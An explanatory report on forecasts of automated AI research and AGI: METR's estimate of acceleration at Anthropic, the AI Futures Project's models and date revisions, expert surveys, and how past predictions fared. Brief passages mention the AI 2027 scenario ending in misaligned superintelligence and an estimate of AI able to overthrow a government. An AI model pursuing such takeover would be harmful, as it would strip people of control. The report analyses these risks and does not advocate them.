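METR saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months, as quoted by Zvi. This matters to the dispute over experiments because METR had access to figures that Whitfill and Wu had to guess. But METR isn't confident in its assessment, its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the project, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

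In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration probably hadn't begun by late 2026, but a modest change in a few poorly measured quantities seems enough to start it.

### Coding and breakthroughs

AI may also speed up some parts of research and barely affect others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, or about half, and further improvements to the same process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress looks explosive for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

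*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. METR tested six AI models as agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR very roughly estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Each agent started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, which would buy an improvement of about 4% at the human price. According to The Decoder, the agents have made only small contributions so far.

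Toby Ord argues that automating coding doesn't supply research breakthroughs. If coding is 60% of the work and AI does it instantly at no cost, research goes 2.5 times as fast. Cheaper or more numerous coding agents can't speed it up further, because the other 40% still takes as long as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability in a growth model. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI labour per unit of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When research needs every task, a company can't make up for the missing ones by doing more of the others.

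Ord's point is a good reason not to treat an automated coder as an automated researcher, but the remaining work may not stay human for long. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, choosing well among the options in an existing project is still a long way from inventing a new way to train models, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Other studies of AI's research ability have had mixed results. In one, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both the ideas and the execution.

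The feedback may not require breakthroughs, since many small improvements could be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration would probably come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. AI could then improve very quickly at optimising its own training but only slowly at jobs where success is hard to measure.

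## How does the AI Futures Project arrive at 2027?

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate dates from this feedback. In April 2025, its forecasters treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI. They moved their forecasts several years later that December, then returned to 2027 in November 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the return, so much of the new forecast depends on how reliable METR's figures are.

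### The scenario of April 2025

*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the story, AI agents become useful in 2025 and 2026, especially for writing code. They speed up research, which produces better agents, and misaligned superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* then offers two possible endings, which run to 2030, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

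Supplements on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security explain the reasoning behind the scenario. Progress in the scenario is much faster than sceptics expect because AI improves its own software without waiting for new chip factories. Alexander, one of the co-authors, describes the sceptics' slower path in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. On that path, a shortage of compute holds back research, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories hold back automation. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, and repeats the cycle over decades.

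Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true. His own median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder (AC), was 2030, which is later than in the story. The team's timelines model gave December 2028.

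The most likely date can come well before the median. Suppose a project has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. The most likely total is 24 months, but there's a 65% chance that the project takes longer, and the median is 36. A story in which every step takes its most likely time would end after 18 months. Detailed scenarios tend to run early for this reason, even when each event is a sensible guess.

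### How the later model works

The project replaced its original forecasting model in December 2025, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new version works roughly like this:

1. Forecasters estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. They do this with an "anchor", a quantity they can measure today and extend to the level an AC would reach.
2. The model projects effective compute forward from trends in chips, staff and AI's own contribution to research. The AC arrives when the projection reaches the required amount.
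3. AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, improves along with its general capability. When its taste and coding are both good enough, it reaches SAR, the superhuman AI researcher.
4. Better research makes effective compute grow faster, which leads to TED-AI and then superintelligence.

The forecast was originally based on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards as models improve, and the forecast date can change a lot depending on the answer.

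In August 2026 the forecasters therefore added two more anchors, revenue and coding uplift. Revenue at the leading AI company has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an AC. They expect revenue to grow more slowly than it has so far, because sales depend on more than capability.

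They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help at all:

months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at AC, and d is the number of months in which uplift minus one doubles. Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

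| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

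Today's uplift makes the biggest difference to the forecast, and researchers have struggled to measure it. The 1.04 figure is the bottom of a range from a METR study. METR thinks that range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a staff survey and is probably too high.

All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date in the full model, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds because he chose the inputs for each anchor by judgement, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model first.

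The step from AC to SAR is harder to check because it depends on research taste. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about 4 times a median researcher's. After seeing an evaluation by P-Zero Research, he raised that figure from 3.7 and also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. Halstead reports that in the evaluation's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers, but the evaluation wasn't public in August. The model also extrapolates taste beyond the human range. If being three standard deviations above the median makes a researcher's ideas 4 times as valuable, the same exponential rule makes the ideas of a system at nine standard deviations 64 times as valuable. There are no human researchers at that level to test the rule on.

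### How the dates have moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model: December 2028; Lifland: 2030 | |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | AI expected to speed up research less before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo lowered the horizon an AC needs |
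| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Two new anchors, and a better score for *AI 2027*'s predictions |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029; Lifland: about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | All: likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

The dates are medians unless marked otherwise. The forecasts in the last two rows assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The project decided only in August that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts were adjusted for slowdowns, but some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Small differences between the early and later rows may therefore mean little.

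In December, the team's new model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one, in significant part because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would help before then. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese article on the revision, instead attributes the delay to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limits on chip supply. These constraints are real, but they aren't the main reason the team gave. In November, METR estimated that AI was already contributing heavily to research at Anthropic. If so, the team was wrong in December to lower its expectations of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated.

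The two best-known forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, hadn't moved closer together by August either, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then less than two and a half years away. When a reader pointed this out, one of the team agreed that it was "increasingly causing me angst". Lifland's 80% interval for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland saying in November that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027. He made that shift of about three years in less than three months because of a single report, after moving his AC date by only half a year between April and August.

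### Scoring reality against the scenario

The team also compares real events with the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates how fast reality is moving relative to it, and stretches the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, one year of the scenario takes 16 months.

In February 2026 the team estimated that real progress was running at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that an AC would arrive in 2028 if progress continued at 65%. By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how the team combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implied an AC in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would imply early 2028.

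Some of the details held up well. The story had Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, while the team found a real gap of about four months on the ECI and thought the index might understate it. The story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", also looked accurate. Its predictions for the middle of that year were less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies hadn't reached OpenBrain's level of security.

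It isn't obvious which predictions belong in such an average. The team's largest quantitative miss was on public awareness of AI, which had barely risen in the survey the team had chosen. The team suspected the survey was a poor measure. A reader replied that it deserved more trust than the team's impressions, because people who follow AI mostly hear from others who do. Both sides ended up open to scoring awareness separately, since AI doesn't advance faster when more people have heard of it. That reason is sound, but taking a failed prediction out of the average after seeing the result also makes the forecast look better. Separately, the team had removed some older predictions about benchmarks and compute from the August assessment.

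Research uplift was also far behind schedule in August, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Research at Anthropic may have changed that much so quickly, but it seems at least as likely that one of the two estimates is far off.

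### From METR's figures to 1.7

The AI Futures team takes METR's central guesses, a doubled pace of progress and an 80% share for AI, and calculates that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce approximately. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If their effects add, it is 1 + 0.8, or 1.8. Starting from the measured 1.9 instead of a round 2 gives 1.67 or 1.72. The choice of formula hardly matters, but the inputs matter a great deal. This table uses the multiplying version:

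| Overall pace compared with before | AI causes 40% of the acceleration | AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (METR's estimate with other companies' models included) | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 2 (METR's central guess) | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 1.55 | 2.41 |

As the team stresses, this is much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Under the rough formula used earlier for Anthropic's staff (with a = 0.5), that productivity gain would raise the overall pace by only about 12%.

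### The November methods

The team then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
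| Uplift per ECI point | The rising research gain from each extra point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A software-driven intelligence explosion, assuming one happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The taste method's estimates run from July to September because its inputs are uncertain. The method based on ECI points gives December if the staff's reports of their uplift are accurate. It gives July if AI was barely helping a year earlier, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months.

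Most of these methods don't account for AI speeding up research as it takes over more of the work, so their dates could be too late. The labour method's date could also be too early, because the staff's reports may be exaggerated.

The filtered model does include the extra speed. The team runs the existing model many times with different plausible inputs and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the middle run, AI had the taste of a median human researcher by September, a stronger starting point than the simple taste method usually assumes, so the model reaches SAR sooner. When the team also requires a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the SAR date moves later, because AI's help grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the others that reach 1.7.

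### Testing the result

Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Zvi notes that Greenblatt at Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The filter treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24, so raising it to 50% would require evidence that is 24 times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7 as it is if the figure is lower. If METR's findings were only 5 times as likely, the chance would rise to about 17%. METR's range is wide and varies a lot with the choice of method, so a ratio of 24 seems hard to justify from the public evidence.

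Forecasters still shouldn't stick closely to the old 4%, because a surprising result is also evidence that the model was wrong. A forecaster who had given the same acceleration a 20% chance would reach 56% with the same fivefold evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked at several explanations for the model's failure, including wrong inputs and wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. Until they know what went wrong, the February 2027 date deserves less weight than the others because it relies on a model that the new evidence had just cast doubt on.

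The six methods are also less independent than they appear, because they rely heavily on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reports, its own ratings of automation, or METR's reading of all these. If the benchmark scores exaggerate real progress, the taste method, the ECI method and the filtered model would all give dates that are too early. Anthropic's redactions make such an error hard for outsiders to spot. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who said the report "is missing too much".

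The taste method is the most robust because it depends only on the faster pace continuing, not on whether AI caused the acceleration or Anthropic got a late gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. July and September 2027 are about 8 and 10 months after the November update. If progress after the update were half as fast, the wait would double and SAR would arrive between March and July 2028, still well before Lifland's earlier median of about 2030.

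So the date depends even more on how close AI already is to the best human researchers than on how fast it's improving. There is little evidence about how close it is, and a forecaster who thinks current systems are much worse at setting a laboratory's direction than at choosing between experiments should expect a later date.

### Objections from outside

Naam objects to the forecast because of the gap between benchmarks and real work. *AI 2027* came with a chart projecting that AI would complete software tasks of several months by late 2026, and of more than a year by the end of 2027. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length of the research tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google. He credits the team with warning that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot.

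At one doubling every four months, even a 100-fold error in level would delay the forecast by only about 27 months. Naam's evidence that the length of real tasks is growing slowly is a more serious problem. The team had partly moved away from it before he wrote. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues told readers that a solid trend in coding uplift would be much better evidence than METR's time horizons, and in August they made uplift their main anchor. But an uplift trend based on staff surveys has its own weaknesses, and the November methods don't use the task data from OpenAI and Google that Naam thinks matters most.

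Another objection is that the model has so many adjustable inputs that its results mainly reflect what its makers already believed. In February 2026, METR published a simpler version by Thomas Kwa with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That was close to Lifland's date at the time for an AC and over two years later than Kokotajlo's. Kwa's model predates METR's work at Anthropic, so it doesn't rebut the November forecast, but it shows that similar models can give quite different dates.

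The team has also found errors of its own. Until August, the model left out the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement in algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely. It also assumed that AI wasn't yet affecting the pace of research, which would have made its dates too early as that became less true. Lifland had long put his own forecasts later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. In August he still did, but by a smaller amount, because the new model was better tested. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was overconfident and used 60%.

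In November the team said that its modelling might contain errors because it had published quickly, but that any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change and thinks much of it was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed AI development and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

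## What do surveys and forecasters predict, and how accurate have they been?

The AI Futures Project is a small team whose forecast dates are unusually early, and most larger groups expect later ones. Surveys of experts and researchers give median dates between 2042 and 2050 for AI that outperforms people at nearly all their work. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect weaker milestones around 2030, and some company leaders talk about 2027 or 2028. It is too early to score those forecasts, but many shorter-range predictions from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked. They mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities and revenue would grow, though most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

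### Who gave which date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. The survey also tracks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. Its latest survey paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024.

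Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, has two well-known questions on general AI. The easier one is when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a text-only Turing test, in which it must convince judges that it is human. The tests for the harder one include a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robotics task, assembling a complicated model car.

Company leaders tend to forecast automated AI research instead of AGI. In May 2026, The Decoder reported Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimates for an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, though a target isn't quite a forecast.

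| Who | When | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI on the market beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
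| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated in September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

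All of these answers predate METR's report on Anthropic.

Differences in definition can't explain the whole spread, and the choice of people to ask also matters a lot. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, which is a harder milestone than the panel's AGI. Its respondents also answered 16 months before the panel did, before a period of very fast progress. Yet their median date is eight years earlier than the panel's.

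Each group has weaknesses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the AI Impacts survey, reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. The sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits. Metaculus forecasters are self-selected. Company leaders know the most about unreleased models, but they have products to sell and money to raise. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI arriving soon.

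Experts also disagree a lot, which a group's median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Assuming AGI happens this century, the typical expert in the 2026 wave gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

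### Dates that keep moving closer

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys have given an earlier date each time. In 2016, they predicted a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

If researchers could predict that their next estimate would be earlier, they should move their current one now, so this trend is weak grounds for expecting the next survey to give 2037. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers have been reacting too slowly, but the evidence is weak. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight.

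Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have moved less. The panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who took part in both the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring, experts gave an 11% chance of level 10 and a 24% chance of level 9.

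A newer poll gives much earlier dates. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. About two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, yet 52% also said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore believe that such a breakthrough is needed and will come within five years, or has already come. This poll deserves less weight than the large surveys because it had only 103 respondents, but it shows how much earlier forecasts can be when AGI is defined more loosely.

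### How the wording changes the answer

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* by 2042, but a 50% chance of machines doing every *occupation* only by 2098, a strange gap of 56 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the same gap in an earlier edition of the survey by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment could delay automation, but the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. If anything, full automation of labour should come first, because some tasks don't belong to any occupation.

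The people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but they think differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps respondents think of tests when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation". The gap narrowed from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still longer than the time until either of the panel's dates.

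AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and giving a range instead of a single median. Combined this way, the 2023 survey responses give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes the researchers' beliefs more fairly than either median alone, but averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which one they would keep if someone pointed out the inconsistency.

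The Forecasting Research Institute had a different wording problem in its LEAP survey. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The Institute then reported the answers as though they were the experts' own probabilities. It corrected its report after the blogger titotal showed why this was wrong in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

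For example, an expert who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid progress.

The AGI question is also about the panel's future opinion, but the problem is smaller there because experts forecast the probability that *more than half* of panellists will agree that AGI exists. An expert who is sure that AGI won't exist can still answer 0%, even if they expect a fifth of their colleagues to say it does.

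### Who changed their minds after METR's report

METR's November assessment led several well-known forecasters to revise their dates within weeks. Eli Lifland is the clearest case because he gave dates for the same milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, before and after the assessment. He moved his forecast from about 2030 to 2027.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, made the most alarming forecast. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, but doesn't say by when. Zvi thinks Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, with later dates.

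The expert panel's median answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Christiano gives a higher chance to something considerably more powerful by late 2027.

Zvi also covers Dwarkesh Patel's updates. Ajeya Cotra was more guarded. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she was describing the result of a simple extrapolation, not making her own forecast.

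Zvi, who puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He thinks other people should have done the same, which seems a bit harsh. It was reasonable to wait for METR before making a large revision, because a company's statements about its own speed are weaker evidence than the judgement of outsiders who have seen its records.

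Naam did not change his view, because he gives more weight to data on real work at OpenAI and Google than to benchmarks. OpenAI's own research also gave sceptics some support, because it found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving.

The five revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because the people who made them had read the same report about one company, and many of them belong to what Mother Jones calls a small world.

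### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two reviews have compared forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered an online survey around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions by himself and others, including those he made after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

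| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% (online survey) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions), end of 2025 | 62% (online survey) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software), end of 2025 | 88% (online survey) | 80.9% |
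| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (panel's experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (online survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
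| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem, end of 2025 | 2% (online survey) | About 0.6% |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came somewhat closer. His own benchmark forecasts were higher than most but still much too low. He expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it nearly reached that score more than three years early. Part of the jump may be due to Epoch AI correcting the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

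The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for LiveCodeBench Pro differ from Todd's, so the direction of this forecasting error is more reliable than its exact size. The Institute agrees on the direction. After its survey wave on AI research and development, it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

This failure wasn't universal, as the two FrontierMath rows show. Respondents to the online survey predicted the score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Several months later, Todd predicted a lower score, even though his forecast was for a date a year further away. The faster growth that began in 2024 continued, but Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

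He also blames the mistake of expecting low benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points. At the low end, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points per period gives 12% after four more periods, while doubling it each period gives 64%. Adding points is a very poor guide near the bottom of the scale, although scores can't keep doubling near the top.

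Todd predicted the time horizon better than most, expecting about six hours by the end of 2026. The panel's median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. It would reach eight hours in about October if it doubled every four months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months, the older pace. Even at that slower pace, the experts' date looks about three years too late.

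The three companies' combined revenue was $30.4 billion, nearly double the predicted $16 billion. Their revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, and at that rate it takes only about five months to grow from the predicted figure to the actual one. That is still a serious error for a forecast that looked just one year ahead.

### The surprise in mathematics

Hardly anyone expected AI to become so good at mathematics so soon. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

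In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, and doing so could take years. In November, an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd notes that even if both proofs turn out to be flawed, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

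The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. Proving theorems is a task, so machines that can do every task by 2042 should be able to solve major open problems by then. Yet the researchers' median for this one task was 12 years later than their median for all tasks. This inconsistency is a strong reason not to treat survey medians as the output of a worked-out model, since respondents seem to judge each question separately by how hard it sounds.

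### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

Some predictions were too high. Respondents to the online survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model scored 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions could explain the gap. But OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so the forecast may have been higher than any model could legitimately score.

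The forecasters also expected Americans' concern about AI to grow much more than it did. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters expected job losses and safety fears to attract public attention sooner. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too high.

Company leaders were usually too optimistic, though less so than their critics claimed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. In late October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a target of an automated researcher by March 2028, about 29 months later. If the same ratio applied, it would arrive between March 2028 and about January 2033. But the rule comes from short-range predictions about products, and automated research may require things nobody yet knows how to build.

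Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while.

### What this implies about dates for AGI

If experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, they may also be predicting AGI too late, but the size of the correction depends on an assumption. Suppose AI can do eight-hour tasks with 80% success by early 2027. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected this to take about four years, but it would have taken about one.

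- If everything after that point takes as long as the expert thought, AGI comes three years earlier, in 2047 instead of 2050.
- If the expert has overestimated every later wait by the same factor of four, the remaining 20 years shrink to five, and AGI comes in 2032.

The second correction is right only if the later steps depend on the same kind of progress as the benchmark does. Many people who forecast late dates deny this. They expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a whole job. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly for a date several decades away.

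People who predict AI's scores a year ahead more accurately don't seem to favor any particular date for AGI. In the online survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it earlier, though the difference was small enough to be chance. This is a rough test of whether late dates come from underestimating AI's progress in general, which should have made people with late dates do worse. Similarly, Todd found superforecasters less accurate than experts on recent progress, yet the superforecasters' median AGI date in the panel is three years earlier than the experts'.

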